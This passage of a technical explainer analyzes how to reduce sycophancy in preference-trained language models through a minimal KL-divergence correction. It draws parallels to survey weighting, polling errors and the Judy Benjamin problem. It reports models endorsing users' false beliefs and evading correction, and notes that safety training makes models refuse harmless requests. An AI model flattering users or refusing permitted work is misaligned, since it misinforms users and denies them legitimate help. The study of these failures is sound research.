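The required penalty λ depends on β both directly and through m₁ and m₀, so a developer who changes β should recompute it. In the Great Wall example, where the agreeing response has a reward of 2, the correction 1 and the evasion 0, λ is 1.36 at β = 10, 1.27 at β = 1 and 1.20 at β = 0.5. When optimization is weak (large β), λ approaches the gap between the two groups' mean rewards, 1.375, and only then is that gap a reasonable first guess for the penalty. When optimization is very strong (small β), λ approaches the gap between the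 best reward in each group, which is 1.

The closed form applies to one prompt at a time. If the limit applies only to the average over many prompts, the developer minimizes the average divergence, and every prompt shares one η because there is only one constraint. The shared η generally has no closed form, so the developer has to solve for it numerically. It can also correct a prompt much less than a separate η would. Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time on each of two prompts, and training raises the rate to 46% on one and lowers it to 18% on the other. The average is 32%, just above the 30% limit, so an η of 0.10 is enough, and it leaves the rates at about 43.5% and 16.5%. Separate limits would have lowered the first rate to 30% and left the second at 18%. Shapira and colleagues still recommend a shared η for large-scale training, because separate values take a lot of computation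 and may not generalize to new prompts.

### What the correction leaves unchanged

The tilt multiplies the probability of every agreeing response by one number and that of every other response by another. This changes how often the policy agrees, but not the relative probabilities of responses within each group. In the example, long endorsements are eight times as common as brief ones both under the trained policy and after the correction.

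The closest policy leaves the distribution inside each group exactly as training left it, because of how KL divergence adds up. The divergence between two policies is the divergence between their rates of agreement, plus the divergence between their distributions inside each group, weighted by how often the first policy gives responses from that group. Changing the relative probabilities of responses inside a group adds to the total without bringing the rate of agreement closer to the limit.

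The projection also preserves any fault within a group. In the example, preference training favored evasion over correction, and the projection does not reverse this. The projected policy agrees with the user as often as the base model did before preference training, so it meets the no-increase constraint exactly. But it corrects the user's false belief only 32% of the time, down from 40%, and evades 38% of the time, up from 30%. Among the agreeing responses, the more elaborate endorsements rose from 20% to 27%.

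The same reasoning shows how the correction affects any other behavior. Let g measure something else about a response, such as its length or whether it contains a warning. Its average within each group stays the same, so

change in average g = (c − q) × ( average g of agreeing responses − average g of the others )

with both averages taken under the trained policy. Suppose that 80% of the agreeing responses in the example have a warm tone, compared with 40% of the others. Agreement falls by 16.2 percentage points, so warmth falls by 0.4 times as much, or 6.5 points. A developer can make this forecast from samples of the trained model before correcting anything. When the limit covers many prompts, the formula applies to each one separately, and the developer then averages the results.

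For a yes-or-no behavior, the difference between the groups in the formula is at most 1, so the behavior's rate cannot shift by more than the rate of agreement does. The shift can still be in an unwelcome direction, because anything more common among the non-agreeing responses increases, including curtness or invented counter-evidence.

In the example, the correction lowers the average reward by 0.129β, because agreeing responses under the trained policy score 0.80β higher on average than the others. It also moves the policy closer to the base model, from 0.133 nats to 0.059, which reduces the divergence penalty in the training objective by 0.075β. The objective therefore falls by a net 0.054β, which equals β times the divergence between the corrected and trained policies.

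These results hold exactly for the ideal policy and a yes-or-no A. With a graded score, the tilt preserves the proportions only among responses with the same score. Helcig and Jaggi point out that this still distinguishes a tilt from a change in sampling temperature, the usual setting for making a model's output more or less varied. Changing the temperature changes the ratio of probabilities between any two tokens that aren't equally likely, including tokens that nobody wanted to penalize.

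### Why least divergence

The derivation assumes that KL divergence is the right measure of closeness. One justification comes from probability theory. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, gives the example of five dice whose average is 3.8. The results 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can occur in 120 different orders, whereas four 4s and a 3 can occur in only five, so the first combination is 24 times as likely. With more dice, such differences grow exponentially, until nearly all rolls with a given average have about the same proportions of the six faces. When the outcomes are not equally likely initially, KL divergence determines those proportions.

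The conditional limit theorem, which Csiszar extended in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984), makes this precise. If n responses are drawn from the trained policy in the example, the chance that no more than 30% of them agree shrinks roughly like exp(−0.054n), where 0.054 is the divergence of the corrected policy from the trained one. Among the rare batches in which this happens, the distribution of a single response approaches the corrected policy as n grows. For a yes-or-no score, this is because selecting these batches changes only the share of responses that agree. The agreeing responses are still distributed like the trained policy's agreeing responses, and the same is true of the others.

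The corrected policy is thus the trained policy as it would look in a batch that met the limit by chance. This is a good description of changing only the rate. But a developer can choose a policy other than the one chance would produce, so the theorem supports the projection only to the extent that the developer is satisfied with everything else about the trained policy.

A second justification starts from rules that any sensible method should obey. John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed such rules in 1980 for revising a probability distribution to fit known averages. As Korbel summarizes them, the method should give a single answer that doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labeled. The answer should also be the same whether separate subsets of outcomes are treated together or apart, and likewise for independent systems. Shore and Johnson argued that only minimizing KL divergence satisfies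 all the rules. They later found a gap in the argument for discrete outcomes, which include a language model's responses. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation…"*, closed it by adding the rule that the original distribution should stay as it is if it already fits the new information. The projection obeys this rule because it leaves the trained policy unchanged when that policy already meets the limit.

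Whether the rules single out KL divergence is still disputed. The philosopher Jos Uffink showed that the original rules allow a family of measures with one adjustable parameter, and the standard logarithmic measure is only one member. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) argues against him that a properly formulated rule for independent systems forces the parameter to take one universal value, which gives the logarithmic form. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) defends the wider family. Korbel sides with the wider family unless one adds a stronger requirement, that the joint distribution of two systems be the product of their separate distributions. He thinks this requirement is appropriate only if the systems are known to be independent. Independence is easier to accept for a chatbot than for the strongly interacting physical systems in the debate, because a model samples its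 replies in unrelated conversations separately.

For a single yes-or-no limit on a single prompt, the measures that correspond to Uffink's family and KL divergence in either order all give the same corrected policy. Each depends on the average of a convex function of the ratio π/π_trained. If the total probability of a group of responses is fixed, this average is smallest when the ratio is the same for every response in the group. The measures can give different policies when A is a graded score, or when one average limit covers prompts with different rates and the measure determines how much the policy changes on each prompt. A measure that accounts for the content of responses, such as Wasserstein distance, can give a different policy even for a single yes-or-no limit on a single prompt.

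### Closeness and value

These arguments do not show that a small divergence means a small change in the model's quality. KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so a trivial change of wording and a dangerous change of advice have the same divergence if the probabilities match. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a harmful instruction, and a new policy raises this to one in a hundred while leaving all other proportions as they were. The divergence is 0.014 nats, about a quarter of the divergence of the correction in the example. The projection would not make such a change, since it can multiply the probability of a non-agreeing response by at most 1.3 in this case. But a developer who judges a new model only by its divergence could miss such a change.

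Because the projection ignores the content of responses, the closest policy may also not be the one users need. Another policy could agree 30% of the time, in the same two ways and proportions as the corrected policy, but correct the user in all other cases and never evade. It would meet the limit just as well and be far more informative. But its divergence from the trained policy is 0.60 nats, eleven times that of the corrected policy, so the projection doesn't select it. To get this policy, a developer would have to limit evasion too, or reward correction directly.

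*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a general condition for when a tilt helps. As the tilt toward an imperfect score grows stronger, the true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with that score, so the score can keep improving while the true value stalls or falls. A tilt against agreement therefore raises the true value only if agreeing responses are worse on average than the trained policy's other responses. On false-belief prompts they usually should be. The exceptions are prompts where the alternatives are even worse, as with the garbled text, or where the measured A also captures something desirable, such as acknowledging the correct part of a user's claim.

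Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected policy is the unique closest one that meets the limit. They say that lowering sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable agreement detector, and that the harder question is whether a model can become less sycophantic without losing the other benefits of preference training. They did not test whether the minimal correction preserves more of those benefits than a cruder penalty would.

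## The same calculation in survey weighting

Survey statisticians have long made the same correction to samples of people, and they know a good deal about how it fails. Suppose that 1,300 people answer a survey about newspapers. According to the census, 30% of the population is aged 60 or over, but 46% of the respondents are. Post-stratification corrects the age mix by giving each respondent a weight, equal to their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

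| Age group | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Read a printed newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 600 | 46.2% | 30% | 0.65 | 50% |
| Under 60 | 700 | 53.8% | 70% | 1.30 | 20% |

Without weights, 33.8% of the sample reads a printed newspaper. With them, the estimate is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 20%, or 29%.

The false-belief example uses the same numbers. The trained policy agreed 46% of the time, the limit was 30%, and the correction multiplied the probability of each agreeing response by 0.65 and of every other response by 1.3.

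### Respondents and responses

The two calculations match term by term:

| Survey | Language model |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Response sampled from the trained policy |
| Age group | Value of the agreement indicator A |
| Group's share of the population | Limit c on average agreement |
| Logarithm of the weight | −ηA, plus a constant |

The logarithms of the two weights, −0.431 and 0.262, differ by 0.693, which is the tilt weight η from the false-belief example. Of all the weightings that reproduce the census age mix, this one has the smallest KL divergence from equal weights, again 0.054 nats.

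Survey weighting has to match a census share exactly, whereas a limit on agreement only sets a maximum. A survey therefore needs correcting whether it includes too few older people or too many.

Pollsters and developers also constrain different things. Pollsters normally calculate weights without looking at the answers they want to estimate, a condition that *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states explicitly. They adjust age to improve the estimate of newspaper reading, whereas a developer adjusts agreement, the behavior that caused concern. If a pollster weighted the sample to match known newspaper readership, the survey would give the right readership however unrepresentative its respondents were. Likewise, the calculation guarantees that a model meets its limit, so evidence that the model has improved has to come from something the developer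 did not constrain.

Most surveys need to match several characteristics. A statistician who knows how many people fall into every combination of age and occupation can post-stratify on the combinations. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, explain that this is often impossible, because the age and occupation counts may come from different files or some combinations may have hardly any respondents. Raking needs only the separate totals for each characteristic, known as margins. Each respondent's weight is the product of a factor for their age group and a factor for their occupation. These factors cancel out of the table's odds ratios, so the association between age and occupation remains as it was in the sample. Kullback (1974), in *The Information in Contingency Tables*, considers it an advantage that the method preserves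 features of the sample that the constraints do not specify, but this helps only if the sample has those features right.

### From contingency tables to simulated patients

Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan with first proposing raking, in 1940. Raking adjusts a table to one margin after another until all of them fit. Deming and Stephan apparently thought it minimized a sum of squared differences. Deville and Särndal recount that it solves a different problem and that Deming noted the mistake in 1943.

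The procedure minimizes KL divergence. C. T. Ireland and Solomon Kullback made this their explicit aim in 1968, and Csiszar later proved that the procedure converges for finite tables under more general conditions than earlier proofs needed. According to *Contingency tables with prescribed marginals*, the squared-difference and KL methods both give the most probable table with the required margins when the sample is large. This result is the survey counterpart of the conditional limit theorem.

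Deville and Särndal's report, published as a journal article in 1992, treated raking as one of a family of "calibration estimators". In 2012 Jens Hainmueller introduced entropy balancing, which reweights one group, such as people who did not receive a treatment, until its averages match those of another group. *Survey calibration for causal inference* (2023) notes that entropy balancing minimizes the same distance as raking. In *FRESH*, Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues (2026) draw simulated patients from a generative model and reweight them to match the averages published for a clinical trial, which is close to how the method is used on language models.

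### Other distances, other weights

A calibration estimator looks for new weights w that match the known totals and stay as close as possible to the starting weights d. Deville and Särndal let the statistician choose the measure of closeness. For the common choices, the solution has the form

w = d · F(λ · x)

where x lists the respondent's characteristics and λ holds the multipliers that make the totals match. A squared (chi-square) distance gives F(u) = 1 + u, so the weights are linear in x. KL divergence from the starting weights gives F(u) = exp(u), the exponential tilt. KL divergence in the opposite order gives F(u) = 1/(1 − u), which statisticians know as empirical likelihood.

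If the only constraint is a set of group sizes, as in the newspaper survey, all of these distances give the post-stratification weights. They differ when the constraint is on a numerical average. Suppose that a sample contains equal numbers of people with 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, an average of 1.5, while the population average is 0.5:

| Number of children | Linear weight | Exponential weight | Empirical likelihood weight |
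|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The weights in every column bring the average to 0.5, but the linear method gives each parent of three a weight of −0.2. It would even find weights for an impossible population average, such as −0.5 children. Negative weights are awkward in a survey, and probabilities can't be negative, so the linear method is unsuitable for a policy.

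The exponential weights are always positive, but they have no upper limit. Sautory notes in *Calibration Techniques*, a guide from the French statistics office INSEE, that raking generally produces larger maximum weights than the linear method, as it does here. Positive weights also require a feasible target, an assumption that *Kpop* (2021) states explicitly. No positive weighting of this sample can produce an average of four children. Fuller and colleagues had this problem with two published survival figures that lay outside the range of outcomes their simulator produced, so they dropped those targets.

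To avoid extreme weights, a statistician can set bounds on them in advance. In its annual business surveys, INSEE by default keeps each weight between half and twice its starting value. If no solution exists, it widens the bounds and, if necessary, merges sectors. With the default bounds, the lowest possible average for the sample of parents is 0.875, so the target of 0.5 could not be met.

Deville and Särndal prove that all these methods give nearly the same estimates in large samples, assuming that the sample's totals approach the population's as the sample grows. That assumption fails for language models, because drawing more responses from a trained policy does not bring its rate of agreement any closer to the limit, so the choice of KL divergence may still matter.

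### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the same operation as a rule for revising beliefs when evidence makes something more or less likely but not certain. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning is for evidence that makes something certain. Suppose a birdwatcher thinks a distant bird is equally likely to be a raven or a crow. She believes 60% of the local ravens and 10% of the local crows nest on the cliffs, so she gives this bird a 35% chance of nesting there. A glimpse of its tail then raises her probability that it is a raven to 80%. Jeffrey's rule keeps the 60% and the 10% and changes only their weights, so the bird's chance of nesting on the cliffs becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

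This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from her earlier beliefs of all those that give the bird an 80% chance of being a raven. The corrected policy keeps the proportions inside each group for the same reason. If the new probability is 100%, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning, which corresponds to banning all other outcomes.

Jeffrey's rule is right only if the glimpse gave her no evidence about nesting beyond its evidence about the species. If the bird flew up from a cliff ledge as she looked, she should also raise the 60% and the 10%. She can't use the rule to decide whether those two figures should change.

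### People missing from a group

Survey weighting depends on a similar condition. The people who answered must resemble those in the same group who did not, at least in the quantity of interest. The error that remains after post-stratification is

Σ (group's share of population) × (average among its respondents − average in the whole group)

Suppose that newspaper readers over 60 are especially willing to answer a survey about newspapers, so that 50% of respondents over 60 read a newspaper, compared with 40% of all people over 60. The true rate in the population is 26%. Weighting by age lowers the estimate from 33.8% to 29%, which corrects for having too many older respondents. The estimate is still 3 points too high because too many of those older respondents are newspaper readers.

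Any set of weights therefore implies an assumption about who responds. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) notes that, under suitable conditions, calibration weights approach the inverse of each person's probability of responding as the sample grows. The weights of 0.65 and 1.3 imply that older people are twice as likely to respond as younger people, and that nothing else about a person affects whether they respond.

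The false-belief example violates this condition if one treats the base model as the population and the trained policy as a skewed sample from it. Preference training also made evasion more common relative to correction, so weighting by agreement alone leaves the correction rate at 32% instead of 40%. Weighting by separate totals for corrections, evasions and agreement would restore all three rates, but a developer would then need a reliable way to tell a correction from an evasion.

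*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average in the November 2026 US midterm elections. The typical miss since 1998 was 2.8 points. Many polls weight respondents by their vote in the previous presidential election, which puts loyal Trump voters and those who have since switched to the Democrats in one group. If the switchers were less willing to answer polls than the loyal voters, the weights would not have corrected for it.

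Morris looked for this error by comparing his poll with a survey of people who had voted. In his poll, 9% of 2024 Trump voters who said they would definitely vote supported Democrats. The figure was 7% in the survey of actual voters, so switchers do not seem to have been missing from his poll. He attributes most of the miss to pollsters' models of who would turn out. He needed the outside survey to check for missing switchers because the weights alone could not show how people in the group had voted.

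The condition also limits what Fuller and colleagues can conclude about two treatments for pancreatic cancer. They reweighted simulated patients from one trial to resemble those in another, then compared survival. The remaining difference reflects the treatments only if the two trials' patients do not differ in any unmeasured way that affects survival. The estimate's margin of error also includes zero difference.

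### Large weights and trimming

Weights can make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people may dominate it. Leslie Kish's standard approximation gives the size of an unweighted sample with about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The approximation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. For the newspaper survey, it gives an effective sample size of 1,176 instead of 1,300, a small loss. The loss is much larger in the earlier case of a policy that agrees 99.99% of the time and has a limit of 50%. In a typical sample of 10,000 responses from that policy, one does not agree and receives a weight of 5,000, which reduces the effective sample size to 4.

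Weighting can also improve precision, because it removes chance variation in the sizes of groups whose members answer differently. Kish's formula does not include this gain, which Sautory notes is larger the more closely the weighting variables predict the answer.

The usual remedy for extreme weights is trimming, which reduces every weight above a chosen maximum to that maximum. The weighted sample then no longer matches the population totals. If the developer caps the weight of the one non-agreeing response at 100, the effective sample size rises from 4 to about 2,080, but the weighted rate of agreement is 98%, far above the 50% limit. Similarly, if a developer caps the penalty on agreement to keep training stable, the cap prevents large changes to the model but leaves much of the excess agreement in place.

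Penalized calibration makes this compromise in a more controlled way. It penalizes missing each total rather than requiring an exact match, and the statistician sets the size of each penalty. Sautory describes a French survey of young adults' incomes that matched the census age and sex distribution exactly but matched less reliable administrative counts only approximately. This kept every weight between 0.2 and 1.8 times its starting value. A developer could likewise treat one limit as binding and others as goals, as long as nobody later reports the goals as guarantees.

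### Wrong totals

Weighting reproduces whatever totals the pollster supplies, whether or not they are right. The political science site Good Authority reweighted a 2024 presidential poll in which Kamala Harris led by 6.0 points. Her lead became 7.3 points when the poll was weighted to match the 2016 electorate, 9.0 for 2020 and 8.8 for 2022. Nothing in the poll could show which electorate would turn out. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found that most surveys that year assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, and that this explains a moderate share of the remaining error in one direction.

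The population totals used for weighting can also be right while some respondents are in the wrong groups. Election results are public, but a pollster who weights by past vote has to find out how each respondent voted, and people misreport it. The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him* compared what people said in early 2026 with votes they had reported much earlier, many of them the day after the 2024 election. Six percent of Trump's voters no longer said they had voted for him, and the share was almost a quarter among those who disapproved of him.

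In a simplified example, a perfectly representative sample contains 500 Trump voters and 500 Harris voters. Thirty of the Trump voters now support the Democrats and say they voted for Harris, while everyone else is loyal and truthful. Support for the Democrats is therefore 53%. The pollster sees 470 Trump voters and 530 Harris voters, weights each group back to 500, and reports 50%, so the weighting introduces a three-point error into a sample that was accurate.

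Before the 2026 midterms, *Total Recall Bias* (Nuttycombe and Foley) estimated that such misreporting was making typical national polls understate the Democrats by 1 to 2 points. Morris attributes most of the polls' eventual error to turnout, but both may have contributed.

Pollsters cannot correct this by subtracting a constant, because the direction of misreporting changes. In earlier elections, people tended to claim they had voted for the winner. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* inferred that weighting by recalled vote raises support for the party that lost, though a reader quoted in *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times* disputed that this always follows. By 2026, Trump's unpopularity had reversed the tendency.

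Weighting by an imperfect measurement can still be better than not weighting. *How Much Measurement Error in Recalled Vote Can Offset Nonresponse Error Reductions* (Nishimura, 2025) simulated 10,000 surveys in which one party's past supporters were less likely to respond. Without weighting by past vote, estimated support for that party's candidate was about 5.3 points too low. Weighting by true past votes removed the bias. When 10% of the rival party's past voters wrongly claimed to have supported this party, the estimate was 3.7 points too low, and when 40% did, it was 9.5 points too low. Weighting no longer helped here once about 15% of the rival's voters misreported. An agreement detector that mislabels responses can cause the same kind of error in a language model.

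The best protection is to record the variable accurately. Immediately after an election, Pew Research Center asks most members of its regular panel how they voted, and it checks official records to see whether they voted at all, according to *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote*. Sautory's general rule is that the survey and the source of the total must measure the same concept at the same time. The same rule applies when a developer compares the base model with the trained policy.

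### From weights to a new model

A survey weight changes how much a person's existing answers count, but a language model has to produce new responses at the corrected rates. Khalifa and colleagues treat this as a separate step, harder than calculating the weights. Once the weights are known, the tilt gives the relative probability of any two responses, but not a way to generate them. They therefore train a second network to imitate the tilted distribution and measure how far it falls short.

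A developer can skip training and use the weighted responses, as a pollster would, to estimate the accuracy, length or warmth of the corrected policy's responses. Fuller and colleagues do this with their simulated patients. They mention that the weighted sample could also be used to fine-tune the model, but they did not try it. The estimate describes the ideal corrected policy, and a trained model may differ from it. Weighting a survey doesn't change anyone's answers, but training can change the mix of responses inside each group or the model's behavior on prompts outside the sample.

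A developer can fill a nearly empty group by sampling more responses, but pollsters have no such remedy for people who refuse to take part. If 10,000 responses contain one that does not agree, a million should contain about a hundred.

Survey targets also differ from behavioral limits because they describe a real population. If an estimate of the number of newspaper readers in a country is wrong, a better survey can show it. A limit on a chatbot's behavior has no population of correct responses to match. The no-increase constraint uses the base model in place of a census, even though the base model has faults.

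## Choosing what to limit, on which prompts and at what level

There is no census to supply the target, so a developer has to decide what to measure, which prompts to measure it on, and what rate to allow. The projection meets whatever limit the developer sets, so a badly chosen limit produces a model that meets it but still serves users poorly.

### Agreement, error and correction

The agreement indicator A is 1 whenever a response endorses the user's belief, whether the belief is true or false. Suppose users state 1,000 beliefs, of which 900 are true, and the trained policy endorses 90% of the true ones and 46% of the false ones. If the developer penalizes all agreement with a tilt that halves the odds of endorsement, the model endorses 82% of the true beliefs and 30% of the false ones, or 74 fewer true beliefs and 16 fewer false ones than before.

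Shapira and colleagues avoid this by penalizing agreement only on false-belief prompts. The developer can label those prompts during training, but the deployed model has to recognize false beliefs without labels. If it cannot, it will treat true and false beliefs alike. Suppose users guess the answer to an obscure question, half of them correctly, and the model agrees with 60% of the guesses either way. To cut its agreement with wrong guesses to 30%, it must also cut its agreement with right ones to 30%, so the limit makes it disagree more often without making it better informed.

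A developer can check for this side effect with matched prompts in which the user is right, and can guard against it by also setting a minimum rate of agreement with true beliefs. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a similar pair of limits for refusals, requiring a high probability of refusal on harmful requests and a low one on harmless requests, because safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. A model that cannot tell the two sets of prompts apart cannot meet both limits, and the conflict shows up during training.

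The developer also has to choose which responses count as failures. Agreement is not the only candidate, since a model that changes the subject leaves the user just as misinformed. In the earlier example with four responses, the developer could instead limit how often the model fails to correct the user:

| Policy | Corrects | Evades | Endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
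| Trained policy | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| Endorsement limited to the base rate | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Failure to correct limited to the base rate | 40% | 23% | 37% |

The two corrections are almost equally far from the trained policy, at 0.054 and 0.057 nats, but they fix different problems. Limiting endorsement is better when the main danger is that the chatbot will endorse a false belief. Limiting failures to correct is better when the user is about to act on the belief and needs to know that it is wrong. Neither limit restores all three base rates.

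### The level of the limit

The base rate is a convenient limit because the developer can measure it and, in theory, always reach it. But it allows as much sycophancy as the base model shows, and OLMo's base model was almost always sycophantic when users named a wrong option.

The limit can also drift if the developer bases it on the previous release each time. If each release may exceed the last by two percentage points to allow for measurement error, sycophancy could rise by 20 points over ten releases without any release failing the test. Keeping one early model as the permanent reference prevents this.

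Human behavior is another possible standard. Based on figures from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, matching the rate at which humans affirm users' actions would mean cutting AI affirmations by about a third. For false beliefs, the developer would have to give people the same prompts and score their replies in the same way. The result would depend heavily on which people were chosen. Experts would rarely endorse a false claim in their own field, but other people might endorse it because they believe it, so their rate would reflect ignorance as well as deference.

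Someone has to justify a fixed target, such as 5%, and meeting it may require a large change. Lowering OLMo's rate from 96.7% to even 20% on prompts that name a wrong option would make each of its other responses about 24 times as likely, which helps users only if those responses are good.

A limit of zero suits failures that are never acceptable, such as confirming a lethal drug dose. It is harder to justify for agreement with ordinary false beliefs, since in the four-response example it requires twice as much divergence as a 10% limit. It also removes every harmless response that the detector mistakes for agreement.

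One reasonable compromise is to set the limit at the base model's rate or a fixed ceiling, whichever is lower. This keeps the model from getting worse where the base model was good and requires it to improve where the base model was bad.

### One penalty for all prompts or one for each

Suppose half of the false beliefs that users state concern health and the other half concern history. The base model agrees with 30% of each. Preference training raises agreement on health to 60% and lowers it on history to 20%, for an average of 40%. The developer can limit the average to 30% or apply the limit to each subject:

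| Policy | Health | History | Average | Divergence from the trained policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Limit on the average (η = 0.52 for both) | 47% | 13% | 30% | 0.026 |
| Limit on each (η = 1.25 for health, 0 for history) | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0.092 |

The shared tilt satisfies the average limit partly by reducing agreement on history, which was already below the limit. The developer could bring agreement on health down to 30% by tightening the average limit to about 18%, but the shared tilt would then reduce agreement on history to 7%. The divergence would be 0.127 nats, more than separate limits require.

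The average limit also depends on the mix of prompts. If the developer calibrates η on equal numbers of health and history prompts but 80% of users' false beliefs concern health, the deployed model will agree 40% of the time. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of mismatch in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, where their method estimates a single penalty on a small set of prompts and then applies it whenever the model generates a response. If each subject has its own 30% limit, the overall rate stays at or below 30% for any mix of the two, because it is a weighted average of their rates.

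Hounie and colleagues gave every training example its own penalty weight, which rose while the example violated its limit. A pass through the data took about 15 minutes, roughly the same as with one shared weight, and memory was not a problem because each example needs only one extra number. These results seem to weaken one of the objections that Shapira and colleagues raise to separate penalties, the amount of computation they require.

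That result does not transfer fully to sycophancy. Hounie and colleagues constrained the probability of a response already in their data, and a network can compute that probability directly. The rate of agreement on a prompt depends on all possible responses, so a developer has to sample many of them to estimate it. With 64 responses and a true rate of 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the developer would need a new set of responses for every prompt.

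Limiting every example instead of the average brought large benefits in experiments by Hounie and colleagues. In one task, a model ranked search results, and the limit required the correct passage to outscore the others by a set margin. With an average limit, tried at five levels of strictness, the worst 5% of violations averaged between 112 and 145 points. Limits on every example brought that figure below 3. In another task, the researchers trained Llama-7B to refuse harmful requests. An average limit strict enough to make the model refuse every harmful test request lowered its win rate against its starting version on ordinary instructions from 50% to 41%. With a limit on every example, it refused 99.8% of the harmful requests and won 45% of the comparisons.

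The models with separate limits also stayed closer to the starting model, which the theory alone cannot explain. Any policy that obeys a limit on every prompt also obeys it on average, so the closest policy under the average limit is always at least as close to the starting model as the closest policy under separate limits. The advantage must therefore come from how training behaved or from the particular limits that Hounie and colleagues compared. It is evidence for their training method, but it does not mean that separate limits can be met without extra divergence from the starting model.

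Generalization is a more serious difficulty. When Hounie and colleagues trained on a different safety dataset, limits on every example changed the model's behavior on the training prompts but barely changed it on new ones. They switched to a subset of another dataset in which all annotators agreed on every label. On a set of preference pairs, the method ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly than a standard method, but no more of the test pairs.

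*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can happen. Suppose a developer must choose a number as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value of x, where x is random and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The right answer is 0, but a developer who sees only a sample will choose the smallest x in it. If small values are fairly common, the error is inversely proportional to the sample size. If they are extremely rare, it may be inversely proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it. Likewise, if the prompts on which a model is most sycophantic almost never appear in the training data, more data of the same kind hardly helps.

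As a remedy, Boero and colleagues propose capping the individual penalty weights. They prove that the cap is equivalent to relaxing some of the limits and adding a fixed penalty per unit of violation, which tends to concentrate the violations on a few examples. As with trimmed survey weights, the hardest cases may remain uncorrected. The cap also limits the damage from a mislabeled prompt. If a user's true belief is labeled false and the model keeps endorsing it, an uncapped weight would keep rising.

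A developer can also group prompts, for example by subject or form of pressure, and set one limit for each group. A few hundred prompts per group are enough to estimate a rate, and the penalties can apply to new prompts from the same groups. However, the groups must separate prompts where training made the behavior worse from prompts where training improved it. Otherwise, the improvements offset the declines within each group, as they do in the overall average.

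### Changing the answers or the prompts

The average can also fall because the mix of prompts changes. A developer can build training data by sampling responses to a pool of prompts, discarding some of the prompt-response pairs in which the response agrees, and training on the rest. In the health and history example, the developer wants to cut the share of agreeing pairs from 40% to 30%. The closest distribution over pairs multiplies the probability of every agreeing pair by 0.75 and of every other pair by 1.17, which corresponds to η = 0.44.

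Because health prompts have more agreeing pairs, their share of the data falls from 50% to about 46%. Agreement is now 49% on health, 14% on history and 30% on average over the filtered data. But users still ask about health as often as before, so a model that reproduced these rates would agree 31.5% of the time. The changed mix accounts for 1.5 of the 10 points of apparent improvement. If the developer discarded every agreeing pair, health prompts would make up only a third of the data, so the model would get less training on health than on history, even though it fails more often on health.

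Philosophers know a version of this effect as the Judy Benjamin problem. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) describes Judy, a soldier lost during a war game. She thinks she is equally likely to be in her own Blue Army's territory or in the Red Army's, each of which is divided into a headquarters area and a second company area. Her base radios that, if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the headquarters area. The message doesn't indicate whose territory she is in, yet among the distributions that fit it, the one with the smallest KL divergence from her earlier beliefs raises the probability of Blue territory from 50% to 53%.

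The shift occurs because a change in the odds inside Red territory adds to the total divergence only in proportion to the new probability of being there. Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 adds 0.131 nats multiplied by that probability, so a slightly lower probability of Red gives a smaller total. The shift grows as the message becomes more one-sided, and the probability of Blue approaches 2/3 as the message comes close to ruling out one of the two Red areas.

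The same thing happens if the developer projects pairs and limits agreement to 30% on health prompts alone. This limit does not depend on how common health prompts are, but their share still falls from 50% to 45%, because correcting them adds less to the total divergence when they are less common.

Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be engaged in "wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, point out that her probability of Blue rises for any announced odds except even ones, so if she knew such a message was coming, she could raise it before hearing the message. They treat the message as evidence about what the base believes, and under their assumptions the probability stays at one half. Peter Williams defended the minimum-divergence answer with the extreme case. If Judy learns that she is not in the Red second company area, three equally likely areas remain,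 two of them Blue, so ordinary conditioning gives Blue a probability of 2/3. A rule that changes smoothly with the announced odds cannot give 2/3 here and one half for every other message.

McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, rejects both answers. He also objects to a shift that Judy could predict, but he finds Grove and Halpern's assumptions about the base's beliefs unrealistic. He argues that in the extreme case the probability should be between 1/2 and 2/3.

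Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, associates their position with minimizing KL divergence in the opposite order. In that order, the old probabilities set the weights, so Judy cannot reduce the divergence contributed by the correction inside Red territory by doubting that she is there, and Blue stays at 50%.

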